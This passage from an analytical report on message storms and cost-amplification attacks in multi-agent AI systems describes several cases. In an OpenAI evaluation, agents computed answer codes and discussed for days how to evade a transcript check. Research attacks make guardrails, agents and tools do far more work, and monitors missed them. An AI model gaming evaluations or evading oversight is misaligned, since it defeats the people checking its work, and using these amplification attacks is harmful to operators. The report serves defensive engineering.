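| Next 3 hours | 765 | 255 | 76 |
| Remaining 115 hours, to the end of 13 July | about 61,000 | about 530 | about 1,200 |

These figures exclude files. Posting started fast, but the hourly rate fell by about a third in the second three hours, even though the number of participants rose by 43 per cent. If each message had kept causing more than one new message, the rate would have risen. A simpler explanation, which fits these first hours at least as well, is that agents posted a lot when they arrived and fewer arrived in the second period.

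Traffic and the number of active agents both peaked on 11 July. OpenAI had launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so part of the growth came from these launches rather than from activity on the board. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in these runs used the board, and they were mostly agents with hopeless tasks. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there were among the 22 per cent of tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to take part.

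### Why the average does not reveal R

Seventy thousand messages and files from 1,200 agents make about 58 items per agent. Very different processes could produce that average:

| What the agents do | R | Total items | Items per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 1,200 agents posts 58 updates on its own work and never responds to anyone | 0 | 69,600 | 58 |
| Agents start 7,000 discussions, and each post prompts 0.9 further posts on average | 0.9 | 70,000 | 58 |
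| One post prompts two more, each of those prompts two, and so on for 15 generations | 2 | 65,535 | 55 |

Here R is the number of posts that one post prompts, which equals the number of deliveries that one delivery causes if every post has the same number of readers. The averages are almost the same, but only traffic with an R of 2 would keep growing.

Dividing all the replies by all the posts doesn't help either. If every reply responds to one earlier post, the result is always below 1, because replies are themselves posts and the first post isn't a reply. In the example with an R of 2, 65,534 of the 65,535 posts are replies, so the average is just under 1. It doesn't show the doubling because half the posts belong to the last generation, which has no replies yet.

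The data show that R was above zero. Wijk and colleagues counted 24,778 messages that had both a label typical of replies and a named sender or recipient, and they suspect that their rule missed many others. More than a third of all messages were therefore probably responses to another agent. Estimating R hour by hour would require a record of which posts each agent had read before writing. The investigators built part of this record by having a model pick out the most important messages that each agent read and wrote. They used it mainly to sort the traffic by topic, but it might also be enough to estimate R.

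### A board makes every post a broadcast

A post on a shared board reaches everyone who looks, including agents that start running after its author has stopped, whereas an e-mail goes only to the recipients its sender chooses. As the number of readers grows, a lower response rate is enough to make traffic grow. If everyone sees every post, that rate falls from about 2 per cent with the first 53 agents to 0.2 per cent with the 533 that Wijk and colleagues counted as active on 11 July.

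The agents must have ignored nearly all the messages they could have read. If 500 of them were active at a time, each posted about one message per hour on average, while 530 new ones appeared on the board. This kind of saturation occurs when agents work in turns and write one answer to many messages.

Useful posts also attracted more readers. An agent with an impossible task would search the server for help and find a list of messages, some from agents with the same task. It would then post its own question or finding, which gave the next agent more to read. The agents began their messages with "zz", probably because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages at the top. About ten hours after the first post, a new agent said it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent the new agent a file of all its own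 notes.

The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Such delegation can multiply messages because one assignment may lead to several smaller ones, each with its own questions and reports. An agent's silence could also prompt messages. When one agent announced a risky experiment and then failed to report back, others spent the next ten minutes posting increasingly worried warnings not to repeat it.

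According to OpenAI, the agents responded so readily because of their training. The company trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that they extended the habit to any shared place where they could leave text. Training then rewarded some of this improvised communication. By the time the evaluation began, training may therefore have already made the models more likely to respond.

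The board became harder to read as it filled up. Agents sent files by splitting them into pieces and storing each piece as a separate entry, so about 5,000 files took up almost a million entries by 13 July. Less than a day after the first post, the list of top-level entries had grown to 14 megabytes. At four characters per token, reading the whole list once would take about 3.5 million tokens, so agents presumably searched it instead. If every agent had read every message, the 63,000 messages would have been read about 76 million times. The true number must be far lower, but nobody seems to have counted how often agents read the board.

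The crowding led some agents to reduce the fan-out themselves. On 10 July one agent, struggling with the number of entries, created a folder as its own inbox and asked others to put their replies there, where only agents that opened the folder would see them. An earlier agent had tried the same thing and received nothing, but this time the idea spread. Wijk and colleagues found 19,504 messages that had used such mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

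### Whether it was a storm

Much of the traffic was purposeful. The investigators classified 53 per cent of the messages as sharing information or ideas (a category that includes most replies), 27 per cent as questions or requests, and 10 per cent as reports of results. The rest were automatic logs and coordination messages, such as a request to hold off changing a shared file. The percentages are approximate because the categories add up to about 70,000 messages, while Wijk and colleagues elsewhere give a total of about 63,000.

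Purposeful messages can still be wasted. Within hours of the first post, the agents worked out how to compute the secret codes that counted as answers. They did not simply submit them, because they believed that a second check would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. For days, hundreds of agents exchanged messages about how to get past this check, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI never ran one. A filter for empty or repetitive messages would have let most of this traffic through.

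This report defines a storm by growth and exhaustion, so useful messages can cause one too. Neither episode clearly qualifies on the published evidence. In the first, a shared service failed, but it is unknown how many messages the agents sent or whether they caused the overload. In the second, posts clearly prompted other posts, and R may have been above 1 for a short period in the first hours. But much of the later growth followed the launch of new agents, and there is no report that messages exhausted the new server. "Self-sustaining traffic" seems a fair description of the second board, though it needed a steady supply of running agents.

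The decline in traffic supports that reading. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an unidentified outside process killed them. Traffic fell sharply over the next two days. Their tables imply that the board received only about 400 recognisable messages between 14 and 19 July, compared with some 70,000 before, although several thousand unclassified entries could include more. The old posts were still there, and a later group of agents found the board and started using it again.

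OpenAI closed the message board after an alert on 19 July. Responders stopped the ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and later removed Artifactory from the agents' environment. The alert was about unusual activity by accounts linked to the server, and the one on 27 June was about a network scan. OpenAI's report mentions no alert triggered by the number of messages.

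## How message traffic grows in ordinary agent teams

An alarm on message count is only useful if the operator knows how much traffic a properly working team generates. Many published figures count tokens instead of messages. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, quoted by Willison, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat with a model, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. In early versions of the system, some of this was waste, because agents distracted each other with too many updates.

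*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, a 2025 comparison, found a much wider range, with teams reading between 4 and 220 times as many input tokens as a single agent across seven datasets. Even a factor of 220 doesn't necessarily indicate a storm, because rereading alone could nearly produce it. If agents reread the whole conversation on every turn, 20 turns take 210 times as much input as one.

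### Team size and structure

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. In the "independent" structure, agents work alone and a program joins their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work. In a decentralised team, all members debate with one another, and a hybrid team does both.

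| Structure | Turns per task | Messages per turn | Messages per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 47% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 0 | 0 | 37% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 0.39 | 10.8 | 46% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 0.41 | 10.7 | 48% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 0.24 | 10.6 | 45% |

Multiplying turns by messages per turn gives about 11 messages per task for each of the three structures that communicate. The hybrid teams took 60 per cent more turns than the centralised ones without sending more messages, so a monitor that counted only messages would have missed the extra work. Kim and colleagues report an "overhead" of 515 per cent for hybrid teams, which they calculated from turns but sometimes describe as messages or tokens.

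Turns rose faster than the number of agents. For a team of n agents, the researchers fitted

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six. The largest teams they tested had nine agents, so their figure of 157 turns for ten is an extrapolation. The formula describes how normal traffic depends on team size and does not describe growth over time. It could hardly have captured a storm, because the researchers capped the number of iterations and gave every system the same budget for reasoning.

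*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a different pattern in teams that develop web applications. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members and rose after that, while total tokens increased throughout. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that in teams of more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little room to reason. An operator therefore can't rely on the literature for the normal level of traffic in a team of eight and has to measure it on the team's own work.

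Whether the traffic is worthwhile also depends on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 81 per cent higher than single agents, because separate agents could study filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, centralised teams scored 50 per cent lower than single agents. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the item in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though neither job needed its own agent.

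### How one claim leads to others

None of these averages shows how often one message causes another. The closest measurement comes from Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* Their basic unit is the claim, a piece of reasoning such as a proposed answer, a correction or an objection. The record of each claim lists the earlier claims it builds on, so a program can trace everything that followed from one original claim. Venkatesh and Cui call that whole set a cascade and measure five sizes:

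- **Delegation cascade:** the number of steps in the tree that forms when an agent hands out a subtask and the recipients divide it further.
- **Revision wave:** the length of a chain in which each claim revises the one before it.
- **Contradiction burst:** the number of agents that dispute the same claim.
- **Merge fan-in:** the number of claims that an agent combines into one.
- **Total cognitive effort:** the number of steps of any kind that descend from one original claim.

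Suppose one agent proposes an answer, a second revises it, a third disputes the original, a fourth improves the revision, and a fifth combines the last three claims. The revision wave has a length of 3, the contradiction burst has a size of 1, and the merge has a fan-in of 3. The total is 5 because the researchers count the original claim in their own example.

The teams had 8 to 512 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, in seven arrangements, including chains, stars and fully connected groups. They worked on question-answering, reasoning, coding and planning problems from four existing benchmarks. Larger teams received more tasks so that most agents had something to do. About 98,000 runs of 20 steps each gave roughly 1.5 million measurements.

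These figures count claims and steps, not messages or deliveries. A claim may reach 511 agents in a fully connected team of 512, but only one or two in a chain. Venkatesh and Cui logged the length of each message but report no totals. The prompt told every agent to correct errors in the others' output and to build on useful earlier reasoning, although the two researchers say that coordination emerged without any instruction to criticise or merge. The prompt's wording probably made responses more common.

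### What the exponents mean

Venkatesh and Cui found that all five sizes fit a truncated power law better than the alternatives they tried. In this distribution, the probability of size x is proportional to

x^(−α) × e^(−x/c)

The exponent α determines how quickly sizes become rarer as they increase. The second factor has little effect when x is well below the cut-off c, but makes sizes far above c extremely rare. The researchers fitted only the tail of each distribution, starting from the size at which the formula matched the data best.

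| Measure | Exponent α | Tail starts at | Largest observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation cascade | 2.28 | 5 | 118 |
| Revision wave | 2.41 | 4 | 74 |
| Contradiction burst | 2.16 | 4 | 83 |
| Merge fan-in | 2.71 | 3 | 33 |
| Total cognitive effort | 2.22 | 8 | 1,320 |

Cascade sizes vary far more than adult heights, which roughly follow a bell curve, with nobody ten times as tall as the average person. With an exponent of 2.22 and no cut-off, half of the cascades in the tail would have fewer than about 14 steps, but the average would be 44 because a few very large ones pull it up. When the exponent is between 2 and 3, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so the measured spread keeps increasing as larger cascades turn up. At 2 or below, even the average would be infinite.

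The cut-off makes both finite. It presumably reflects limits on steps, agents and the amount of text a model can read, as Venkatesh and Cui suggest. For total effort, the cut-off is 57, which lowers the average in the tail to about 17.

That cut-off can't be right for the largest cascades, though. It implies that practically none of the 123,400 cascades in the tail should exceed 800 steps, but the largest had 1,320. Combining teams of 8 with teams of 512 in one fit may explain the mismatch. The paper also gives two different counts of cascades, 411,300 in one table and about 170,000 in another. The broad finding, that most cascades are small and a few are enormous, is more believable than the exact parameters.

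### Whether ordinary teams operate near R = 1

Venkatesh and Cui explain the large variation with a branching process like the one behind the reproduction number R. In their model, each claim that an agent takes up generates an average of λ new claims. They argue that the teams operate near λ = 1, where cascades come in all sizes, but they base this on the shape of the distribution and report no estimate of λ from the records.

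The shape doesn't fit very well. A simple branching process at R = 1 does produce a power law, but it is a standard result that the exponent for its total size is 1.5. The difference from 2.22 is large, as the share of cascades with at least eight steps that reach a given size shows:

| Size reached | Exponent 2.22, cut-off 57 | Exponent 2.22, no cut-off | R = 1 (exponent 1.5), no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
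| 16 or more | 33% | 43% | 71% |
| 80 or more | 0.8% | 6% | 32% |
| 800 or more | practically none | 0.4% | 10% |

If some claims draw far more responses than others, the exponent at R = 1 can be higher than 1.5, but in the standard theory it stays at or below 2. Ending each run after 20 steps would remove the largest cascades without changing the slope much for the smaller ones. A few settings do have exponents below 2, such as delegation in planning tasks among densely connected agents (1.94). Contradiction bursts count the direct responses to one claim and merges count the inputs to one, so neither can be compared with the prediction of a branching process, which is for the size of the whole family.

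A mixture of tasks with different values of R seems at least as plausible. If R is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the combined cascade sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 2. The exponent is higher if values close to 1 are rare. Teams that are nearly all well below the threshold could therefore produce something like the observed tail.

Venkatesh and Cui also propose that agents prefer claims that have already attracted attention. With their measured exponent of 0.16, a claim with 100 times as much activity as another is only about twice as likely to attract the next response. The preference could contribute to the variation, but it looks too weak to produce a power law on its own.

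The size of the largest cascade grew roughly as N^0.85 for a team of N agents, so a team 64 times as large had a largest cascade about 34 times as large. Larger teams had more tasks and so probably more cascades, and the largest cascade tends to be bigger when there are more of them, so this growth could have happened without a rise in R. Venkatesh and Cui's calculation based on this effect predicts an exponent of 0.82, very close to the 0.85 they measured.

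### Repeated steps and missed endings

Ordinary teams also get stuck in loops. Cemri, Pan and their co-authors (2025) examined 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks to build the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the usual reference for this problem. They distinguished 14 kinds of failure. Step repetition, in which an agent repeats completed work, made up 15.7 per cent of the failures, and not recognising that a task was complete made up another 12.4 per cent. In a later summary, Cemri, Pan and Stoica call these two "looping" and "failing to stop".

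The percentages don't show how long the loops lasted or how many messages they contained, and the models have since been replaced. Some of the repetition may also be a single agent rerunning the same search, which sends no messages to other agents.

Repetition is a poor warning sign in any case. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71 per cent of successful runs and 59 per cent of failed ones, so stopping every run that repeated a step would have ended a larger share of the successes than of the failures.

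*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST is based on teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace, and argues that step repetition doesn't arise when every agent keeps its own context. That seems too strong, because the agent that kept answering old e-mails in the live test worked from its own inbox and memory.

Tasks that undo each other have no natural end. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language and without knowing about the others. The agents took the interference for sabotage and fought back, sometimes with scripts that repeatedly found and killed the others' processes. Such a conflict can continue without any messages. After four hours, most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and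 Opus 4.6 had ended by force or were still going, while 98 per cent of those with the newer Mythos 5 had ended in a truce.

### Many similar agents at once

The same study reports the most extreme traffic figure for a team without an attacker. Anthropic's researchers asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

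This flood exhausted a shared service, but it probably wasn't self-sustaining in the sense of R, because the programs sent their requests on a timer. Like the scripts that Ash left running in the live test, they probably used no tokens, so the agents' bills might have looked normal.

Anthropic attributes such failures to how alike the agents are. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of a shared code repository. This is another reason to doubt that agents' responses are independent.

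### Large bursts of useful work

Some heavy traffic is worthwhile. Anthropic's researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's findings were in parts of the code that the separate agents were not told to search. In the parts both searched, the number of tokens used per flaw was similar. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so stopping the team because it used four times as many tokens would have lost most of the results.

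Counting finished work may separate good traffic from bad more reliably than counting activity. When teams of 80 agents spent 12 hours building a game, those on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted. Teams on newer models got most of their changes accepted. Some managed this because their agents rarely edited each other's files, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that agents are working together well.

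Venkatesh and Cui found a similar sign in their cascades. Merges made up 19 per cent of the steps in a median-sized cascade but 8 per cent in the largest one per cent of cascades, where delegations and contradictions were more common. The teams kept opening new lines of work without bringing them together. Of the most active runs, 68 per cent failed.

They then tested a remedy that leaves productive cascades alone. Software compares the number of merges in each cascade with the number expected for its length. If the shortfall exceeds a set limit, the software holds back new branches, has the open ones combined and sends the result to every agent. They set the limit for each kind of task and team from earlier records of the same kind. Task success was 2 to 12 per cent higher than in the same teams without the software, with the largest gains in planning by densely connected teams.

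Such records are necessary because normal traffic varies so much with the task and the network. The fitted cut-off for delegation cascades was 15 for question answering in a chain and 61 for planning in a dense network. A limit that suits the first would constantly interrupt the second. Even among the most active runs, which failed most often, 32 per cent succeeded.

Ordinary delegation can be hard to tell from a storm in its early generations. Suppose a coordinator divides a job among five agents and each of them divides its part among five more. The team sends 5 messages, then 25, just as a storm with an R of 5 would. Over the next two generations, the 25 workers report to the five agents above them, who then send 5 reports to the coordinator. A storm would send 125 and then 625 messages. But if the job needs four levels of delegation, the legitimate traffic also grows from 5 to 25, 125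 and 625, and the team sends 780 assignments before the first report comes back.

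## Attacks that make each message more expensive to process

The total load on a multi-agent system is

load = number of deliveries × average work per delivery

where work can mean tokens, seconds of computing time or money. A coordination storm increases the number of deliveries, but an attacker can also make each delivery more expensive. Unlike CORBA, which depends on agents repeating an instruction to each other, such an attack works even when R is zero.

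Suppose a crafted text multiplies the work by a, and a share f of all deliveries contains it. The load then grows by a factor of

1 + f(a − 1)

If a is 100, the load nearly doubles when just one delivery in a hundred contains the text.

### A guardrail that every message has to pass

Many agent systems use a guardrail, a service that inspects messages before an agent receives or acts on them. Simple guardrails look for forbidden words or commands, which is quick and takes a predictable time. Newer ones use a language model that reads the message and the surrounding conversation, writes an analysis and then decides whether to allow or block the message. The agent has to wait for this decision, and the message can affect how long the analysis gets.

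Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, built an attack on this kind of guardrail. Their text imitates the layout of a safety analysis, so the model treats it as part of its own assignment and writes far more than necessary. It made the analysis 13 to 63 times as long on the eight models tested. The researchers call this token amplification, but they counted characters. Six older methods, most of which give a model puzzles or other unrelated work, lengthened the analysis by at most 20 per cent, because a guardrail inspects a puzzle without trying to solve it. The researchers developed their text on one small open model, and it also worked on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

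They argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow the imitated layout more faithfully. Their own test with web agents doesn't fit this claim well. The same text multiplied the delay by 27.6 on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, but only by 6.9 on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers built the multi-agent systems with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents into a workflow. GPT-4o-mini ran the agents, and a Qwen reasoning model ran the guardrail that checked the messages between them. The 25 tasks came from five fields, including healthcare and law. The crafted text could enter through a tool's output, a message from another agent, the agents' shared memory, or the user's instruction. Each amplification factor is the ratio of the guardrail's work under attack to its work in the normal case.

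| Route | Tokens, average | Tokens, maximum | Latency, average | Latency, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 9.7× | 115.8× | 10.3× | 106.0× |
| Agent message | 7.2× | 115.2× | 8.0× | 148.2× |
| Shared memory | 4.3× | 40.3× | 3.3× | 27.8× |
| User instruction | 1.6× | 4.1× | 1.6× | 3.4× |

The slowest check of an agent message took 730.8 seconds, just over 12 minutes. A normal check must have taken about five seconds. The longest analyses exceeded 82,000 tokens and ended only because they reached the model's output limit.

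The averages depend heavily on a few extreme cases. If each of the 25 tasks counts once, the task with a factor of 115.2 contributes 4.6 to the average of 7.2 for agent messages, and the other 24 tasks average 2.7. The average also differed greatly between fields, at 12.3 in healthcare and 1.3 in law. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the routes closest to outside data are the most vulnerable. The user's instruction was clearly the least effective route for an attack, but a single extreme case could have reversed the order of tool output and agent messages.

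### Three checks for one document, and one queue for everyone

In one of the three LangGraph arrangements, an agent collects a document and passes it to three specialists that work in parallel. The guardrail checks each copy separately, so one crafted document causes three long checks. A harmless document would also be checked three times, so the attack adds no messages, but sending the document to three specialists triples the extra computation. The delays add up if the specialists share one guardrail that handles one message at a time, but if the checks run at the same time on separate computers, each specialist waits only for its own.

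A second arrangement had four stages in a row, with a check between each stage and the next. As agents reworded the text, they removed the wording about security, but tables and headings tended to survive. When one agent rearranged the material into a table, the guardrail's analysis grew from 135 to 20,425 characters. A message can therefore take more computation to check as it moves through a system, even if the number of messages stays the same.

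The third arrangement had a supervisor and four workers that shared one guardrail. A shared guardrail is a bottleneck because it keeps up only as long as

messages per second × seconds per check < 1

At five seconds per check, the guardrail can handle 12 messages a minute. If six arrive each minute, it is busy half the time. During a single check of 730.8 seconds, 73 messages would pile up, and clearing them would take about 12 more minutes. If every check took eight times as long, the guardrail could handle only 1.5 messages a minute and the queue would keep growing. Eight times as many normal messages would overload it equally.

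In the experiment, one affected worker used more than 12 minutes of the guardrail's time. The other workers waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3 per cent. That is a serious slowdown, but *From Shield to Target* overstates it by describing it as paralysis of the entire system. A single 12-minute check at the head of the queue should have delayed most of the other workers for longer than this, so perhaps the 12 minutes were spread over several checks. A time limit on checks would free the queue sooner, but the operator would then have to block unchecked messages or let them through.

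### Agents that don't recognise that they have finished

An attacker can also make the agent itself do more work. Agents usually decide when a task is complete, and the model that makes this decision also reads outside web pages, documents and tool results. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted text in such material to make agents treat their tasks as unfinished. One agent needed six steps to find out which two capitals in South-East Asia are furthest apart. With the planted text, it took 24 steps to answer and spent most of them looking for the same distances on different websites.

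A step is one round in which the agent reasons and then acts, for instance by searching the web. If the agent normally takes T steps and takes T′ with the planted text, the step amplification factor is

T′ / T

The token amplification factor is the same ratio, calculated for tokens used. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it at least doubled the number of steps. They tested eight models in the same agent program on 60 research and reasoning tasks, with simulated tools.

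| Model | Steps | Tokens | Tasks on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 4.31× | 4.74× | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.22× | 4.64× | 77% |
| Grok-4 | 4.07× | 4.48× | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.87× | 4.26× | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 3.73× | 4.10× | 97% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 3.34× | 3.67× | 87% |
| GLM-5 | 2.61× | 2.87× | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.49× | 2.74× | 82% |
| Average | 3.57× | 3.93× | 86% |

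The highest step factor in any single case was 25. The success rates are for a persistent attacker. The software first tested which kinds of pressure worked on each model, then had 20 rounds per task, with up to three attempts in each, and could learn from its failures. Ten fixed strategies without this preparation multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average. Tasks with answers that an agent could verify, such as mathematics, were generally harder to prolong than open-ended ones.

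The token factors are less trustworthy than the step factors. Xu and colleagues compared six methods of attack on the eight models, and in all 48 combinations the token factor is 1.1 times the step factor, to within rounding. Separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the token factors were probably calculated from the step factors. If an agent rereads its whole history at every step, the true token factor could be much higher. Going from 7 steps to 25, a step factor of 3.57, would multiply the amount it reads by about 11.6.

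### Tools that deliver the right answer slowly

In the capitals example, the agent eventually gave the same answer as it did without the attack. Two other studies designed attacks that leave the final answer unchanged, so that checking it doesn't reveal a problem.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, modified tool servers, the programs through which agents look things up or perform actions. A normal server returns its result after one call, but the modified servers required several more calls, each with long filler text that the agent had to write, before returning the correct result. Across six models and two standard sets of tool-use tasks, 76 to 96 per cent of queries ended with both a long chain of calls and a successful answer, depending on the model and task set. Without the attack, the agents succeeded on 84 to 100 per cent.

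The agents wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per query, 65 to 658 times the normal amount. Mistral Large had the largest increase but the smallest total, writing 57,255 tokens instead of 87 on one set of tasks. Seed-32B wrote 90,298 instead of 950, which is only 95 times as many. The multiple depends largely on how short the normal response is, so an operator estimating a bill needs the totals.

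The researchers also asked the models to monitor their own behaviour and had two safety models review the full record of calls, but these monitors flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks. Such monitors mainly check for harmful content, and the long calls looked like a normal part of using the tool.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tried a similar attack on OpenClaw, the agent platform used in the ClawWorm trials and the live test. They wrote a skill that fetches news headlines but first requires several rounds of "verification". They made three versions, each with more rounds and longer filler than the last. The factors here compare input tokens with those of a normal request to the same model.

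| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3× | 6.9× | 16.4× |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.8× | 2.7× | 2.9× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.2× | 3.8× | 5.1× |

The agents returned the expected result in eight of the nine cases. Claude with the third version was the exception and also the most expensive case, at about $1.01 compared with $0.19 for a normal request. These prices are upper limits because they ignore discounts for recently processed text, which made up about 90 per cent of the input for Gemini with the third version.

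Output grew by a factor of 2 to 16, much less than in *Beyond Max Tokens*. The OpenClaw agents could write and run programs, and they soon used a short script to produce the filler instead of writing it themselves. Most of the remaining cost came from rereading the conversation at every call. The simulator in *Beyond Max Tokens* gave its agents only one tool, so its figures probably overstate the attack's effect on agents with more tools.

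Whether anyone notices the extra calls depends on how the agent reports its work. Dong and colleagues point out that a chat window may display every call, while a terminal may show only brief progress messages and a scheduled task may show nothing while it runs. In a multi-agent system, the recipient is often another agent that sees only the finished answer.

### Fan-out and cost per message combined

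No study appears to have measured growth in the number of messages together with growth in the processing each message needs, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose an agent passes a document to three others, and each of these passes it to three more, where it stops, making 12 deliveries. One shared guardrail checks each delivery, and a normal check takes 700 tokens and five seconds. A crafted document multiplies the tokens by 7.2 and the time by 8.0, the average increases measured for agent messages in LangGraph.

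| Document | Deliveries | Tokens for checks | Time on the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, sent to one agent | 1 | 700 | 5 seconds |
| Crafted, sent to one agent | 1 | 5,040 | 40 seconds |
| Harmless, passed on | 12 | 8,400 | 1 minute |
| Crafted, passed on | 12 | 60,480 | 8 minutes |

Passing the crafted document to 12 agents uses 86 times as many tokens as one normal check. Only a factor of 7.2 comes from the attack, because a harmless document would have gone to the same 12 agents. If one of the 12 checks took 730.8 seconds instead of 40, the total time would rise from 8 minutes to nearly 20.

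This calculation assumes that the text keeps its effect each time an agent rewords it, and that agents pass on messages that take a lot of processing as often as those that take little. A guardrail that eventually blocks the document would stop it from spreading. Long checks also slow down a storm, because agents can't respond to a message until the guardrail has approved it. Suppose R is 2, an agent takes 30 seconds to respond, and the guardrail has enough capacity to check all messages at once. Traffic then doubles every 35 seconds if a check takes five seconds, but only every 70 seconds if it takes 40, which gives the operator more time to react.

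### From single agents to a network

Only the LangGraph results come from a multi-agent system, and its workflow largely fixed the number of messages. *From Shield to Target* also tested coding, web and desktop agents, with maximum factors of 36, 131 and 18, but these agents worked alone, as did those in the other three studies.

LoopTrap would increase message traffic only if the extra steps involved other agents. In the tests, they were mostly searches and visits to web pages. If an agent instead had to ask a research agent for every search, 25 steps would cause 50 deliveries, compared with 14 for seven steps. This traffic would still end when the first agent finished. To spread further, the planted text would have to carry over into the agent's messages and affect the agents that read them. Xu and colleagues consider this possible but leave it to future work.

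The attacks through tools and skills don't spread this way, because the answer the agent passes on is correct and contains none of the filler. Their cost grows with the number of agents that use the same tool. If a manager divides a job among ten workers and all of them use the modified tool, the operator pays for ten long chains of calls. A malicious skill with oversized instructions could also make every incoming message more expensive to process, even when the agent isn't using the skill, because OpenClaw includes the instructions for every active skill in each call to the model. Dong and colleagues did not measure this effect.

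Agents can also slow each other down without exchanging messages if their models run on the same computers. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the long chains of calls roughly halved the speed of an unrelated job on the same server. A team that runs its own models could have this problem, but a single attacked agent would probably make little difference to a large commercial provider.

Slow processing could lead to more messages if agents resend requests that go unanswered. An agent that resends its request after every minute without an answer would send 12 more copies during a check of 730.8 seconds. If the copies contained the same crafted text, each could take another 12 minutes to check. None of the four studies appears to have measured such retries.

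## Limiting how much agents can send

A limit on sending can contain message traffic even when nobody knows what caused it. A token bucket caps how fast an agent sends, a hop limit caps the length of a chain of messages, and a message budget caps the traffic one task can cause. Traffic can stay within any one of these limits and still overload a service.

To compare them, suppose there are 100 agents, each of which answers every message it receives with a message to ten others, so R is 10, and each generation takes one minute. The first message causes 10 deliveries, the answers to those cause 100, and the next answers cause 1,000. Without a limit, the total passes 1.1 million deliveries in the sixth generation.

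### Token buckets

A token bucket holds permits to send. (Engineers call the permits tokens, but they have nothing to do with tokens of text.) The bucket starts with b permits and gains r permits per minute, but never holds more than b. Each message uses one permit, and an agent with an empty bucket has to wait. In t minutes, an agent can use the b permits it started with and the rt permits that arrive, so it sends at most

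b + rt

messages. The burst size b lets an agent answer several messages at once after a quiet period, while r limits its long-term average.

With r = 2 and b = 10, an agent can send at most 130 messages in an hour. A hundred agents can send 13,000, or 130,000 deliveries if each message goes to ten agents. In the example storm, the buckets have no effect for the first four generations because the agents still have saved permits. After that, each agent has about 100 deliveries to answer and receives two permits per minute. Traffic drops from 10,000 deliveries in the fourth generation to 2,000 a minute, and the total for the first hour is about 123,000. The buckets stop traffic from growing, but the storm continues because each message adds ten deliveries to the queues.

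Limits on individual agents don't protect a service that all of them share. A guardrail that can check 12 messages a minute could receive 200 from these agents. To keep the total within the guardrail's capacity, each agent could send only about one message every eight minutes, which is too slow for most work. The operator needs another bucket at the guardrail, shared by all the agents. At OpenAI, the agents on the message board probably posted about one message an hour each, so a limit of two a minute would rarely have affected them.

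A bucket also has to count all the traffic it is meant to limit. The ARPANET's cap didn't help in 1980 because it left out forwarded updates. Among agents, if a bucket takes one permit per message, a broadcast to 100 agents uses the same single permit as a note to one. Taking one permit per delivery would avoid this.

### Hop limits

With a hop limit of h and a fan-out of k, one starting message can cause at most

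k + k² + … + k^h

deliveries. For k = 10 and h = 3 that is 1,110, and the storm ends after the third generation. The total depends heavily on the limit, since a fourth hop would allow 11,110 deliveries and a fifth 111,110. Hop limits work best against reply loops between two agents, where k is 1 and the total is simply h.

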